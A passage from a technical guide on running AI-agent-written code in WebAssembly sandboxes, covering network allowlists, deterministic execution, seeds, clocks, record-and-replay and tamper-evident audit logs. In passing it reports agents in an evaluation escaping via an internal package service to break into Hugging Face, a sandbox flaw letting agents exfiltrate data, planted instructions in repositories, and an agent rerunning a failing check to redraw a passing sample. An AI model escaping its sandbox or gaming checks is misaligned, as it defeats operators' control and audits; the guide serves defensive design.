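That second condition is hard to meet when the agent runs code. If the guest prints an email address, the host can't tell whether it came from a trusted setting or from a customer's delivery note. The cautious approach is to treat everything a program prints as if a customer had written it. In the orders job, the report's recipient should therefore come from the employee's request or from a fixed list, and the tool should reject any other recipient.

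### What an allowed service can reach

Deputies also exist outside the host, since any service on the allowlist can act on a guest's behalf. If a service fetches web pages on request, the guest can get every page that the service can, so an allowlist with a single entry can give the guest access to most of the internet. The guest can also publish data through any allowed service that publishes what people send it.

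Allowing access to a popular service often gives the guest more access than it needs. Cloudflare's example allowlist contains `github.com` and `npmjs.org`, which developers need for downloading code and packages, but both also let account holders upload material for anyone to read. If the guest only needs to download, the host should allow only download requests and remove any credentials the guest tries to send.

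Three cases from 2026 support the rule. According to OpenAI's incident report, agents in a July evaluation reached the internet through an internal package service and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. A service that a sandbox may use therefore needs as much protection as the sandbox itself. In October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that researchers had found a then-unfixed flaw in Vercel Sandbox that let an approved server pass data to an unapproved one. Operators therefore have to consider what happens after the first connection. In November, Docker fixed a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that, according to PCQuest, could have sent developers' keys to destinations they had not approved, so a proxy has to check the destination against the approval every time it uses a key.

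None of these sandboxes used WebAssembly, but the lesson is about what the host grants access to, so it applies equally to a WebAssembly host that allows the same service or runs the same kind of proxy.

Before allowing a service, the operator should therefore find out whether it contacts addresses that its users supply, whether it stores what they send, who can read what it stores, and whether other sandboxes use it. The exchange-rate service should be low risk, since it only has to return a number for a currency and a date. A package service is usually riskier because it contacts outside servers as part of its normal work, keeps files, and often serves many sandboxes at once.

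### Settings for the two jobs

For the orders job, the guest gets no network access. The host uses the API key only to fetch the eight rates before the first program starts. If the company later wants each order converted at the rate for that order's date, the host can add `get_rate` with a wider date range and a matching call limit.

The agent that fixes a bug in a large repository can't work this way, because it has to install packages. Tuttle suggests allowing access to the package registry during a trusted setup step and withdrawing it before any generated code runs. Vercel and Cloudflare let the operator change the rules while a sandbox is running. On Vercel, each new policy completely replaces the old one. The change can fail, so the harness should confirm that it succeeded before starting the next step.

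Agents often discover mid-task that they need another package. Restoring network access at that point would give it to code that has already read the repository and perhaps a planted instruction. It is safer for the harness to download the package, scan it and copy it into the sandbox. The model can still choose the package's name, so the harness should accept only names and versions from a list someone has approved.

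## Making a run repeatable: clocks, randomness and other sources of variation

For an auditor to reproduce a run's exact output later, the host must control every value that could vary between runs. WebAssembly's design documents describe the format's nondeterminism as limited and local. It arises only in a few listed cases, and in each the runtime must choose from a limited set of results.

Native programs have more sources of variation than WebAssembly programs. Chromium's *Deterministic execution* lists those for Native Client, an older Google sandbox that ran machine code in the browser. They include the instruction that identifies the processor, the process ID, and the memory addresses the system assigns to a program. WebAssembly has no instruction that identifies the processor, WASI doesn't provide a process ID, and a guest never sees real addresses.

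| What can vary | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| NaN bit patterns | Different bits in a "not a number" result | Make Wasmtime use one standard pattern |
| Relaxed SIMD instructions | Different results on different processors in edge cases | Switch them off, or force the standard results |
| Threads | Reads and writes of shared memory happen in a different order | Switch off threads and shared memory |
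| Memory and table growth | Growth succeeds on one run and fails on another | Allocate everything at the start, or end the run when the system refuses |
| Stack exhaustion | The guest traps at a different depth | Keep the same runtime and settings, and discard the run's output |
| Timer-based interruption | The guest stops at a different point | Use fuel |
| Clocks | Every reading differs | Supply a virtual clock |
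| Randomness | Every random byte differs | Supply a seeded generator |
| Directory order | File names arrive in a different order | Sort them in the host |
| File timestamps | Creation, change and access times differ | Set them before the run, or keep files in memory |
| Environment variables and arguments | Language, time zone or settings differ | Pass a short fixed list |
| Network replies | Content and timing differ | Fetch before the run, or record |
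| Asynchronous calls | Another call finishes first | Make one call at a time, or fix the order |
| Runtime version | A fix or new feature changes behaviour | Store the version and the module with the run |

### Why ordinary arithmetic already repeats

IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point numbers (the usual format for fractions), defines one correctly rounded result for each addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root. Native programs can still give different results on different machines, because a compiler may merge a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds only once, or use old Intel registers that carry extra digits.

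WebAssembly's ordinary arithmetic instructions give the same numerical results on every machine because each has a fixed precision and a fixed way of rounding. For example, adding 0.1 and 0.2 always gives 0.30000000000000004. WebAssembly has no instructions for sines or logarithms, so a library compiled into the module calculates them using the same steps on every machine. White (2024), in *Will the float number computation be consistent in vary arch*, asked Wasmtime's developers whether results would match across processors. Lann Martin replied that the specification leaves some freedom over NaN values, which shouldn't affect other values.

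The order of operations still matters. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If a program adds up order files in the sequence the directory lists them, and that sequence varies between runs, the total can change in the last digit even though the arithmetic is repeatable.

NaN, short for "not a number", is the result of operations such as infinity minus infinity. The 64-bit format has about nine quadrillion bit patterns for NaN, and different processors use different ones. For infinity minus infinity, an Intel processor sets the sign bit and an ARM processor leaves it clear, so one of the eight stored bytes is FF on Intel and 7F on ARM. Processors also differ in when they pass on a NaN they receive and when they create a new one, as a Wasmtime developer explained in a bug report from October 2025. Python prints `nan` either way, so the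 orders report would look the same, but a file of numbers written as raw bytes would differ.

Relaxed SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) instructions, the vector instructions added in version 3.0 of WebAssembly, can give results that differ between processors in more than the bits of a NaN. Rossberg (2025) explains that some vector instructions from version 2.0 need extra work on some processors to give the specified result, and that the relaxed versions skip this work for speed. A Firefox test on Searchfox, a site for browsing source code, takes the minimum or maximum of two values in two variants that differ in which value is NaN. ARM64 processors return 65535 for both variants, while Intel-type processors return 65535 for one and 0 for the other.

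### The deterministic profile and the matching settings

A profile is a subset of WebAssembly for a particular kind of host. Version 3.0 defines a deterministic profile, which allows only one result where an instruction could otherwise give several. Rossberg says it was defined for blockchains and replayable systems. It currently covers NaN values and the relaxed SIMD instructions.

According to WebAssembly's *Profiles*, a profile may only remove behaviours, and compilers should produce code that works under the full language. The operator can therefore run the same interpreter file with or without the deterministic profile.

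Under the profile, `memory.grow` and `table.grow` may still fail unpredictably, because a machine can always run out of memory. The profile also covers only instructions, so it can't make a host function return the same clock reading on every run.

In Wasmtime, the operator gets the profile's behaviour from individual settings. For the orders job, these would be:

```
config.cranelift_nan_canonicalization(true);
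config.wasm_relaxed_simd(false);
config.wasm_threads(false);
config.consume_fuel(true);
```

The first line makes Wasmtime replace every NaN with one standard pattern. It is off by default because it adds a check after floating-point operations. The second line rejects any module that contains relaxed SIMD instructions, which Wasmtime otherwise accepts and translates into whatever is fastest on the machine. If the module needs them, `relaxed_simd_deterministic(true)` keeps them but makes them run somewhat more slowly. The third line rejects shared memory. These settings affect compilation, so an operator who stores a compiled interpreter has to apply them when compiling it.

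The settings make runs repeatable only if Wasmtime implements them correctly. The maintainer Alex Crichton, answering a question from Degenbaev (2024) in *Determinism of Wasm SIMD in Wasmtime*, wrote that any nondeterminism with these settings counts as a bug, and that bugs do happen. The project had no automated random testing of NaN handling at the time, because it had nothing to compare the results with. NaN handling in Wasmtime 19 and earlier also missed the instruction that converts a 64-bit floating-point number to 32 bits. Version 20 fixed this, so a program that exposes NaN bits could give different output after the upgrade.

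Blockchains depend heavily on these settings, because many machines run the same module and have to agree on the result. *We should ban floating point operations from parachain runtimes! Or not?*, a post on the Polkadot blockchain's forum, reports that many of these modules contained floating-point code that no developer had knowingly added. It came in with libraries, sometimes several layers down. Parity's *Struct sc_executor_wasmtime::Semantics* documents the NaN setting used by a host that runs these modules. The post also raises the concern that a future version of Wasmtime might optimise floating-point code differently. If that changed the results for ordinary numbers, it would be a bug, but the possibility is a good reason to store the exact runtime version with each run.

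### When memory or stack runs out

Allocating the guest's maximum memory in advance doesn't fully remove the problem. According to WebAssembly's design documents, the system may reserve addresses and still fail to find physical memory when the guest first uses them. On Linux, the kernel then usually kills a process. The auditor loses that run but doesn't get a wrong report.

A less obvious failure occurs when `memory.grow` returns −1 on a busy machine and the guest carries on. The program might then process the file in smaller pieces, add the amounts in a different order, and produce a total that no later run can match. Native Client addressed this by reporting failed allocations to the host instead of the guest. Wasmtime's command-line tool has an option, `trap_on_grow_failure`, that stops the guest when growth fails.

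However, that option also stops a guest that only reaches the operator's cap, when the model could have fixed the code after receiving a `MemoryError`. A host written in Rust can handle the two cases differently with its own limiter, which returns the ordinary failure at the cap and traps when the operating system doesn't provide the requested memory.

Stack exhaustion takes less work to handle. The depth at which it happens depends on how Wasmtime compiled the functions, so it can change with the version or processor. In Kulchitskiy's *Possible determinism issues* (2022), a discussion among Wasmtime's users and developers, Chris Fallin points out that this depth can't affect any call that returns normally, because an overflow ends the instance. After an overflow, the harness should discard the run's files and record the cause. Python's own recursion limit normally applies first, and because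 it counts calls, it stops the program at the same depth each time.

### Three kinds of clock

WASI has a system clock (called the wall clock in version 0.2), which gives the date and time, and a monotonic clock, which only moves forward and is meant for measuring durations. The host has to replace both and drive them from a single counter, or one could advance an hour while the other stands still. The Wasmtime project recommends wasi-virt, which wraps a component in substitute interfaces. A host that uses Wasmtime's Rust library can supply its own clocks directly.

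A virtual clock usually starts at the real time when the job began, which the host logs. After that it can behave in three ways:

- A **frozen clock** gives the same time at every reading.
- A **step clock** moves forward by a fixed amount at each reading, such as 1 millisecond.
- A **fuel clock** moves forward with the fuel the guest has used, for example by 1 nanosecond per unit.

Suppose a program waits five seconds by reading the clock in a loop, with each round using 1,000 units of its billion-unit budget.

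| | Frozen | Step of 1 ms | 1 ns per unit of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five-second loop | Runs until the fuel is gone | Ends after 5,000 readings and 5 million units | Needs 5 billion units, so the fuel runs out first |
| Measured time for a long calculation | Zero | 1 ms, however long it is | Proportional to the fuel it used |
| What shifts later timestamps | Nothing | An extra clock reading | Any change in fuel use, including one from a new Wasmtime version |

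Whether the loop finishes within the budget also depends on how far the clock advances at each step. If it advanced 1 microsecond per reading, the loop would take 5 million rounds and exhaust the budget, as it does with the fuel clock. If the fuel clock instead advanced 10 nanoseconds per unit, the loop would end after 500 million units, half the budget.

A step clock is the best default for agent-written programs. It lets most waiting loops finish, and its timestamps stay the same on a different runtime as long as the program reads the clock the same number of times. A fuel clock is better if the program compares the speed of two methods, since a step clock would measure them as equal. A fuel clock's readings are repeatable only when fuel counts are.

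The orders job needs only a date, so even a frozen clock would probably be enough. The host should still choose the date, because when a run starts at 23:30 UTC on Monday, it is already Tuesday in Paris. The guest can't determine which date the company wants unless the host or the request specifies it.

### What a frozen clock breaks

When the clock is frozen, a waiting loop fails visibly because the guest runs out of fuel, but a timeout can fail without any sign. For example, a program that should retry a failing operation for two seconds and then use a fallback keeps retrying, because the two seconds never pass. A program that reports its speed can raise an error even though its code is correct. In Python, dividing 4,000 rows by an elapsed time of zero raises an error, and the model may then waste a turn trying to repair the code.

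Frozen clocks also commonly break certificate checks. A web server proves its identity with a certificate that has a start date and an expiry date, and the client compares both with its clock. If the host freezes the clock at 1 January 1970, which is zero in Unix time, every modern certificate appears not yet valid. A clock frozen at the date of an old run is more dangerous, because the client would accept a certificate that has expired since then. A guest on a virtual clock should therefore never make its own encrypted connections to live servers. In the orders job, the host, which uses the real time, connects to the exchange-rate service.

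A frozen clock also breaks programs that order records by timestamp. If a program timestamps each correction to an order and keeps the latest, every correction gets the same timestamp, and the one it keeps depends on how it breaks ties. Two temporary files named after their creation time get the same name, so the second may overwrite the first. A step clock avoids both problems because no two readings are equal, but the step must be large enough that readings still differ after the program rounds them. With a step of 1 millisecond, a program that names files by the second would still give different files the same name.

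### How sleep should behave

When a guest calls sleep for five seconds, the host should move the virtual clock forward by five seconds and return at once. The clock then reads as it would after a real sleep, without the delay. If the host returned without moving the clock, a loop that sleeps briefly and checks a deadline would spin until its fuel ran out. If the host really waited but didn't move the clock, the loop would still never reach its deadline, and it would run much more slowly.

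Some sleep functions also report how much time was left when the program woke up. Chromium lists this as a source of variation, because a real system may wake a program early. A virtual sleep always lasts the full time, so the host reports zero.

A program can now skip a year in one call, which might push its clock past the dates it is supposed to handle. The host should cap the total time a program can skip, perhaps at an hour per run, and return an error beyond that.

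In WASI 0.3, a guest can have several waits open at once through `wait-for` and `wait-until`. The host then moves the virtual clock to the earliest of them and wakes that task. But if a guest starts a network request and a two-second timer together, the timer would always fire first if the host jumped the clock, even if the service replies in 50 milliseconds. The host can avoid this by waiting for the real reply first and counting every reply as taking, say, 100 milliseconds of virtual time. If the service never replies, the host stops waiting when its own real-time timer expires, reports the timeout to the guest and logs it.

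### Clocks and timing attacks

Some hosts restrict clocks for security rather than repeatability. Cloudflare Workers, which runs programs from many customers in one process, stops the clock while a program computes and updates it only after input or output. This makes it harder for a program to time its own operations precisely and use those timings to infer another customer's secrets from shared parts of the processor.

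Chromium's document makes a more general point: a sandbox can't fully prevent a program from signalling through side effects, such as making the machine slower, but it can prevent a confined program from receiving such signals by denying it every source of variation. The virtual clocks described above have this effect as a by-product, since none of them depends on real time. Giving the guest network access can undo it, because a server that an attacker controls can do the timing or send the real time back.

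### Files and environment variables

Operating systems list a directory's contents in an order that depends on the file system and the directory's history, so two directories with the same contents can produce different listings. The host should sort the names before returning them. Sorting inside the program also works, but the model would have to include the sort in every program it writes.

File timestamps are harder to make repeatable because the virtual clock doesn't control them. When the guest writes `/out/report.json`, the real operating system stamps the file with the real time. If a program compares this timestamp with its own clock, the file may appear to have been written in the future. The host can set fixed times on input files before the run. For files that the guest creates, the cleanest solution is an in-memory filesystem that takes its timestamps from the virtual clock.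 WASI 0.1 also exposes inode numbers, which the filesystem uses to identify files, and these change whenever the host makes a new copy of the files.

A read may also return fewer bytes than a program asked for, and a program that treats each piece as a complete record could then behave differently. For local files, the host can always return the full amount unless the file ends first. The WASI Subgroup notes that, as of WASI 0.3, a request for random bytes may also return fewer than the guest asked for. A repeatable host should always deliver the full amount here too.

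The guest should get only the environment variables it needs, with values the host has logged. The language setting can change how a program formats or sorts text, and the time zone can change the date in the report.

### The order in which calls finish

A guest might request the pound and dollar exchange rates at the same time and start by converting the purchases in whichever currency's rate arrives first. The order of the replies then changes the order in which the guest adds the converted amounts, and perhaps the last digit of the grand total.

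WASI 0.3 makes such programs easier to write. WebAssembly's *Concurrency Explainer* lists six internal sources of variation that come with its asynchronous calls. For example, if two events are ready, the guest may receive either first, and if several suspended tasks can continue, they may do so in any order. The effects are milder than those of real threads because tasks currently switch only at defined points, so one can't interrupt another in the middle of an addition. A host that implements the deterministic profile can remove all six sources.

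As of March 2026, Wasmtime's developers had made no effort to make task scheduling deterministic, according to Joel Dice, who works on its asynchronous support. In the discussion that Kulchitskiy started, Dice wrote that any determinism was "a happy coincidence". He told another developer, who had assumed that repeatable imports would be enough, that some of the functions involved belong to Wasmtime itself, so the host can't replace them.

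The host can choose the event loop that drives the guest, including a repeatable one. Asupersync, a Rust library, advertises a test mode with virtual time and a repeatable schedule. Dice suspected that Wasmtime would still introduce variation of its own. Until Wasmtime's developers settle whether it does, the dependable choice for repeatable runs is a guest that makes one blocking call at a time, as ordinary Python on WASI 0.1 does. The orders job doesn't need concurrent calls, because the host has already fetched the rates.

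### Seeds

A pseudorandom generator computes a long sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting value, called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. If the host uses such a generator to answer every request for random bytes, anyone with the seed can repeat the run.

The host can use one fixed seed for every run or draw a fresh seed from the operating system each time and log it. A fixed seed is simpler, needs no log, and suits a test that should give the same answer on every developer's machine. In real work, though, it can make random checks predictable. In the orders job, the program checks 20 of the 4,000 rows at random. With a fixed seed and the same number of rows, it would check the same 20 positions every day and never the other 3,980. An employee who knew those positions could falsify any other row without the check detecting it.

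A fresh seed solves this, as long as the model can't keep redrawing the sample. If every program in a job gets a new seed, an agent whose check fails can rerun the program and perhaps get a sample that passes. Using one seed for the whole job prevents this, though the model could still write a program that sets its own seed. If the company relies on the sample as a control, the host should choose the rows and put their numbers in `/data`.

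Interpreters also have their own seeds. Python adds a random value to the calculation that places strings in a set, so looping over a set of country codes can give a different order in each run. The random value is meant to stop attackers from slowing the program down with strings that all land in the same place. The host can fix the value with the environment variable `PYTHONHASHSEED`. If the variable isn't set, CPython draws the value from the host's random import, so seeding that import is enough. Setting `PYTHONHASHSEED` separately lets a tester change the order of sets while keeping the sample the same. A known value weakens Python's defence against such strings, but the fuel limit caps the computation they can cause.

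The JavaScript engine QuickJS seeds `Math.random` from the clock, so freezing the clock at the same time in every run also fixes the seed, even if the host supplies fresh random bytes. Snapshots can have the same effect. If the host saves the interpreter's memory after the generator has been seeded, every guest restored from that copy continues the same sequence.

### Why cryptographic keys need another source

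A cryptographic key protects something only if nobody else can work it out. If a seeded generator produces the key, anyone with the log can reproduce it, including every auditor and anyone who obtains a backup. A short seed is worse still, because an attacker can try every possible value. Testing all of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds at a million a second would take about 72 minutes.

WASI 0.2 has separate functions for secure and insecure random bytes. Its specification requires deterministic hosts to leave out the secure function instead of filling it with predictable data. WASI 0.1 has only one function for both purposes, so a Python program uses it both to shuffle a list and to create a password. A host that seeds this function makes its output predictable, so it must make sure that nothing from the sandbox is used as a key, password or login token.

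If a job needs a secret, such as a password for downloading the report, the host can create it and, as with an API key, give the guest only a placeholder. The host then inserts the real value after the run. Because the placeholder is the same every time, the program's output still repeats, and the secret never enters the log.

### How many seeds a test needs

A fixed seed can also hide bugs. Suppose four of the 4,000 delivery notes contain a character that the checking code can't handle. The program crashes only if its sample of 20 includes at least one of those rows, which happens with about 2% of seeds.

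If the operator tests with a single fixed seed, the chance that this seed misses the bug is 98%. Repeating the test a thousand times doesn't help, because each run draws the same 20 rows. With fresh, independent seeds, the chance that *n* runs all miss the bug is 0.98ⁿ. Fifty runs find it with a probability of 64%. To reach 95%, the operator needs

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

or 149 runs. For 99%, it takes 228. A handy approximation for 95% is 3 divided by the bug's frequency, which gives 150 here and 3,000 for a bug that appears once in a thousand runs.

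At Pydantic's 16 milliseconds per start, 149 sandboxes take about 2.4 seconds to start, so a test on this scale adds little delay for a program that the company plans to reuse. The figure of 149 holds only if the bug depends on the seed alone. If the bug depends on the date or the order in which a directory's files are listed, the tester has to vary those as well. When a run fails, the developer can use its logged seed to repeat the failure at once.

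### The orders job, run twice

Suppose the company cuts its report down to three countries and one foreign currency, and runs the same program on the same orders.csv on Monday and Tuesday:

```
Monday
{"made": "2026-11-09T09:14:03",
 "countries": ["FR", "GB", "DE"],
 "gbp_rate": 1.1402,
 "gb_total": 5701.0,
 "checked": [212, 1740, 3305]}

Tuesday
{"made": "2026-11-10T16:40:27",
 "countries": ["DE", "FR", "GB"],
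 "gbp_rate": 1.1387,
 "gb_total": 5693.5,
 "checked": [978, 2051, 3466]}
```

The two reports are the same length but differ in 31 bytes. The same three country codes appear in a different order because the program builds its list of countries from a set. The British orders total £5,000 on both days, but the exchange rate changed. The host can remove the differences one at a time by giving Tuesday's run Monday's values.

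| Fix added | What now matches | Bytes that still differ |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 31 |
| Clock starts at Monday's logged time | 8 digits of the date and time | 23 |
| Rates come from Monday's saved file | 3 digits of the rate and 4 of the total | 16 |
| `PYTHONHASHSEED` has Monday's value | 6 letters in the country list | 10 |
| Random generator starts from Monday's seed | 10 digits of the row numbers | 0 |

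Fixing only some sources of variation is of little use to an auditor who compares hashes, because a single different byte changes the hash. The fixes also have to be in place before the original run, because nobody can later recover a seed or clock reading that the host didn't control or log.

The files' timestamps on disk still differ after the last fix, so the auditor should compare the contents of the two reports rather than zip archives of them. A zip archive normally stores the timestamps and would differ even if the reports match. To check for variation between processors, the operator can run the program once on an Intel machine and once on an ARM machine with the same seed, starting time and rates. NaN bits and relaxed SIMD results can differ between processors even if two runs on one machine match.

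## Recording, replaying and auditing a run

The host can make the orders job repeatable because it chooses the date, the seed and the rates before the run. It can't choose what a live service will reply, so it has to log the reply and give the guest the same one when it repeats the run. Doing this for every value that enters a run from outside is called record and replay. A log also helps with values the host does control, since it shows the exact call where two runs diverge.

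### Logging at the import boundary

Outside values can enter a native program through system calls, memory it shares with other programs, and processor instructions that read a timer. In a WebAssembly guest, nearly all of them enter through imports, so the recorder can work in the host and leave the guest's code alone. Written in Python, recording and replaying look roughly like this:

```python
def record(call, args, memory):
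    sent = bytes_passed_in(call, args, memory)
    result, written = run_host_function(call, args, memory)
    log.append((call, args, sent, result, written))
    return result

def replay(call, args, memory):
    sent = bytes_passed_in(call, args, memory)
    entry = log.next()                       # None at the end of the log
    if entry is None or entry[:3] != (call, args, sent):
        stop("mismatch", entry, call, args, sent)
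    result, written = entry[3:]
    for address, data in written:
        memory[address:address + len(data)] = data
    return result
```

The recorder has to save the data a call reads or writes in the guest's memory, as well as the call's arguments. When the guest prints a line with `fd_write`, it passes only the text's position and length in linear memory, so the recorder also copies the text, as `sent`. For `fd_read`, it saves what the host wrote into the guest's memory and where. The addresses are the same in every run because linear memory always starts at zero.

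A recorder for WASI 0.1 therefore needs information about how each function uses memory. In a 2023 discussion, Wasmtime developers said that components make this easier because their typed interfaces describe every value that crosses the boundary. They also considered keeping a second copy of the guest's memory. The guest would write to both copies and compare them on every read, and a difference would mean that something outside the guest had changed the data. This catches any change without information about the host's functions, but it doubles memory use and slows every read and write.

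During replay, host functions only return results from the log, so no file changes and no request leaves the machine. If the log shows the guest opening orders.csv but the replayed guest opens another file, the replay has to stop, because every later result in the log belongs to a different sequence of calls. The order of entries matters even when calls look identical, since two readings of the clock have the same arguments but return different times. At the end, the host also checks that the guest used every entry and finished the same way as in the recorded run.

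If a call might hang, the recorder should log the request before running the function and the result afterwards. If it logs both afterwards, a call that freezes the run will be missing from the log.

### The record an auditor needs

The log of calls is only part of what an auditor needs to repeat the orders job.

| Item | Orders job | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The program and the model's reply that contained it | The text of the Python program | Nobody can rerun it, because the model may write a different one |
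| Module | The CPython file and its hash | Another interpreter may give another result |
| Inputs | orders.csv, the rates file and their hashes | A changed total may come from changed data |
| Configuration | Fuel, memory, NaN and vector settings, and environment variables | A difference may come from the settings |
| Runtime | Exact Wasmtime version, compiler and processor type | A difference may come from an upgrade |
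| Seed and clock rule | The job's seed, the starting time and a step of 1 ms | The sample and timestamps change |
| Grants | `/data` read-only, `/out` read-write, no network | Nobody can tell what the program could have reached |
| Host calls in order | The log | Nobody can find where two runs diverge |
| Ending | Exit code 0 | A stop by the timer may look like a crash |
| Outputs | Hashes of report.json and the printed text | The rerun has nothing to match |

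An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a file is the right one, but somebody still has to keep the file. Every job uses the same interpreter, so the host can store each version once.

Wasmtime's *WasmChecksum* describes a checksum that lets a replay verify that it has exactly the module Wasmtime originally compiled. When Wasmtime loads stored machine code, its default version check compares only the major version number. Code compiled by a different minor release can therefore pass, so the record of a run needs the full version number.

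*PACE* (2026), which presents a system for controlling what agents' tools may do, keeps a similar list for its experiments that includes the exact revision of the code, data, model and policy. It counts a replay as successful only if every field that should repeat does.

### A log for the orders job

Here is part of the log for Monday's run of the short report. Most of the missing entries come from the interpreter as it starts up and loads its libraries.

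```
  1  random_get      24 bytes                        -> 24 bytes
...
301  path_open       folder 3, "orders.csv", read    -> file 5
302  fd_read         file 5, up to 8,192 bytes       -> 8,192 bytes
...
351  fd_read         file 5, up to 8,192 bytes       -> 0 bytes, end of file
352  fd_close        file 5                          -> ok
353  path_open       folder 3, "rates.json", read    -> file 5
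...
420  clock_time_get  system clock                    -> 2026-11-09 09:14:03.007
421  path_open       folder 4, "report.json", write  -> file 5
422  fd_write        file 5, 138 bytes               -> 138 bytes written
423  fd_close        file 5                          -> ok
424  proc_exit       code 0
```

Reading the 400 KB of orders 8,192 bytes at a time takes 49 calls, plus one to detect the end of the file. Entry 420 is the eighth reading of a step clock, so the clock shows 7 milliseconds past the starting time.

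If the log stores a hash of each piece of orders.csv the program read, and the host keeps the file separately, 424 entries of about 200 bytes each take about 85 KB. A job that runs five such programs needs about 825 KB, including one copy of the file. A company that runs a thousand such jobs a day would store about 300 GB a year before compression. Putting the file's contents into every log would roughly triple that.

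Since this job has no live inputs, the auditor can also repeat it without using the logged answers. The host runs the program again with the same files, seed and clock rule, makes a second log and compares it with the first. This also tests the host's functions, which a replay from the log skips.

### Chained hashes

Someone who wants to hide a false total might edit the log as well as the report. The host can make this visible by hashing each entry together with the hash before it:

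hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ followed by entry i)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns data of any length into 32 bytes. The chain starts with h₀, the hash of the modules, settings and other items in the record. Starting with this hash ties the log to those items.

A toy version computes each hash by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the entry, and keeping the last three digits. Suppose the chain starts at 500 and somebody later changes the pound's rate from 1.1402 to 1.1502.

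| Entry | Original value | Hash | Altered value | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, 09:14 | 914 | 414 | 914 | 414 |
| Pound rate | 1402 | 300 | 1502 | 400 |
| British total | 5701 | 801 | 5701 | 501 |

The last hash is now 501 instead of 801, although the last entry is the same. With this toy rule, a forger could restore 801 by changing the total to 6001. Nobody knows a practical way to do the same with SHA-256.

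But the forger can recompute every hash after the edit and replace the old ones. The host therefore has to send the last hash and the number of entries to a separate machine that the forger can't write to. This takes a few dozen bytes for each program. An auditor who recomputes the chain and gets a different last hash knows that someone changed, removed or added an entry.

The chain can't show that the host gave the program correct data. A host under an attacker's control could run the program with a false exchange rate and produce a log, a report and a set of hashes that all agree. To detect that, the auditor needs evidence from outside the company, such as the exchange-rate service's published figures.

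### Recorders for WebAssembly

In July 2025 a developer, arjunr2, proposed building record and replay into Wasmtime. The recorder logs calls to imports and the values that cross a component's interfaces. Recording slowed a run of the compression library zstd by 4–5%, not counting the time to write the log to disk. The proposal excluded replaying a log with an updated version of the module. This limit is reasonable for auditing, though inconvenient for a developer testing a fix.

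The review pointed out that a host can change a guest's exported memory directly, without any import call. Chris Fallin suggested refusing to record plain modules that export a memory or a table. That rule would exclude WASI 0.1 modules, which export their memory so that the host's functions can use it. A recorder for CPython on WASI 0.1 has to log the host's changes to memory instead.

The author closed that proposal without merging it and prepared a fuller version, *Feature-complete RR* (arjunr2, 2025), which reported an overhead of 4–8% and support for asynchronous calls. Crichton replied in December that the change touched too much of the runtime to review at once and asked for it in small pieces. The Bytecode Alliance's *wasmtime v42.0.0* lists the first configuration settings for the feature. In April 2026, the author submitted another piece, *RR #3* (arjunr2, 2026), which reviewers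 were still discussing later that month.

A host that builds Wasmtime with the `rr` feature can now choose recording or replaying in the settings, which Wasmtime checks for conflicts with determinism. The settings don't mean a complete recorder is ready. An operator who needs one now should log calls in its own host functions, then switch if the built-in version passes its tests.

For components, *proxy component* can record and replay calls outside the runtime. It generates a wrapper that passes each call through and records the arguments and results as readable text. A second mode replays the calls from the recording, and a third supplies random results, which helps test how a program handles replies that no real service has given yet.

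*Wasm-R3* (Baek, Getz and colleagues, 2024) puts the recorder inside the guest. The paper presents this as the first record-and-replay technique for WebAssembly and uses it to turn real web applications into 27 standalone benchmarks. Each benchmark keeps the application's code unchanged and replaces the browser with generated replay code. An auditor could use the same approach to give a colleague a run that can be replayed without a special host. *Execution-Aware Program Reduction for WebAssembly via Record and Replay* (Baek, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings to shrink programs that trigger bugs in a runtime, so that the runtime's developers have less code to search.

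A prototype from February 2026, which its developer described in a Bytecode Alliance discussion, delays real effects until the run ends. When the guest tries to write a file or contact a server, the host logs the request and returns an answer from a recording or a simulation. A separate step then selects which requests to carry out. For the orders job, the host could hold back report.json until it has checked the totals. The method works less well if the program's next step depends on a real reply, because the simulated answer may be wrong.

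### Recorders for native programs

The agent that fixes a bug in a large repository runs ordinary Linux tools, so its host needs a different recorder. One option is rr, which logs the results of system calls and runs a program's threads one at a time. *Engineering Record and Replay for Deployability* (O'Callahan et al., 2017) reports that rr slowed four of five workloads by less than a factor of two. The fifth, a parallel software build, took almost eight times as long, partly because rr uses only one processor core. rr also needs the processor's performance counters, which many cloud virtual machines don't expose.

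DetTrace removes the variation instead of logging it. It intercepts system calls and gives a container repeatable times, random bytes and scheduling, much as a WebAssembly host does through imports. In *Reproducible Containers*, Navarro Leija and colleagues (2020) found that software builds took 3.49 times as long on average, while a long biology calculation slowed by less than 2%. Builds slow down more because they make system calls more often. Hermit, which Meta released as open source in 2022, builds on the same idea, but the operator still has to keep the starting files and network replies fixed.

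Exact replay probably adds too much overhead for routine work on the repository. The harness can instead keep a snapshot of the starting files, a log of commands and their output, and hashes of the changed files. It can then use rr or DetTrace only when a test fails unpredictably.

### Recording the model

The model that wrote the programs is also part of the orders job, and its output usually can't be repeated. An operator can send a seed and set the sampling temperature to zero, which limits the randomness in the choice of words. The output may still change if the company that hosts the model changes its software or hardware. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore treats a seed as useful information about the configuration, not as a guarantee of identical output.

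A model's reply can be recorded and replayed like a reply from any other service. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that records each reply under a hash of the whole request, including the model's name, the messages and the tool descriptions. On replay, a request with the same hash gets the recorded reply. If the harness puts the current time into every message, the hash changes and the lookup fails. A strict replay, which fails on any unrecorded request, will therefore expose code that puts the real time into a request.

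*Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for such a replay. The task, code and settings must stay fixed. The software around the model must behave the same way when it gets the same inputs. The log must contain every reply, tool result and scheduling decision that affects the run. An asynchronous harness can easily break this third condition, because it may log two tool results without logging which one the agent received first. Finally, the replay must check both a logged reply's position and the request that led to it before returning the reply.

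The word "replay" can mean much less than this. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder that seals each agent run in a file, and distinguishes reconstructing that run from sending the same inputs to a live model, which may answer differently. A later paper about the recorder, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), lists what each mode does. The "mocked" mode runs the recorded command again with stored replies. The "exact" mode runs nothing and only reports whether the record has a locked environment and a seed for every call. A vendor that offers "replay" could mean any of these, so an auditor should ask which.

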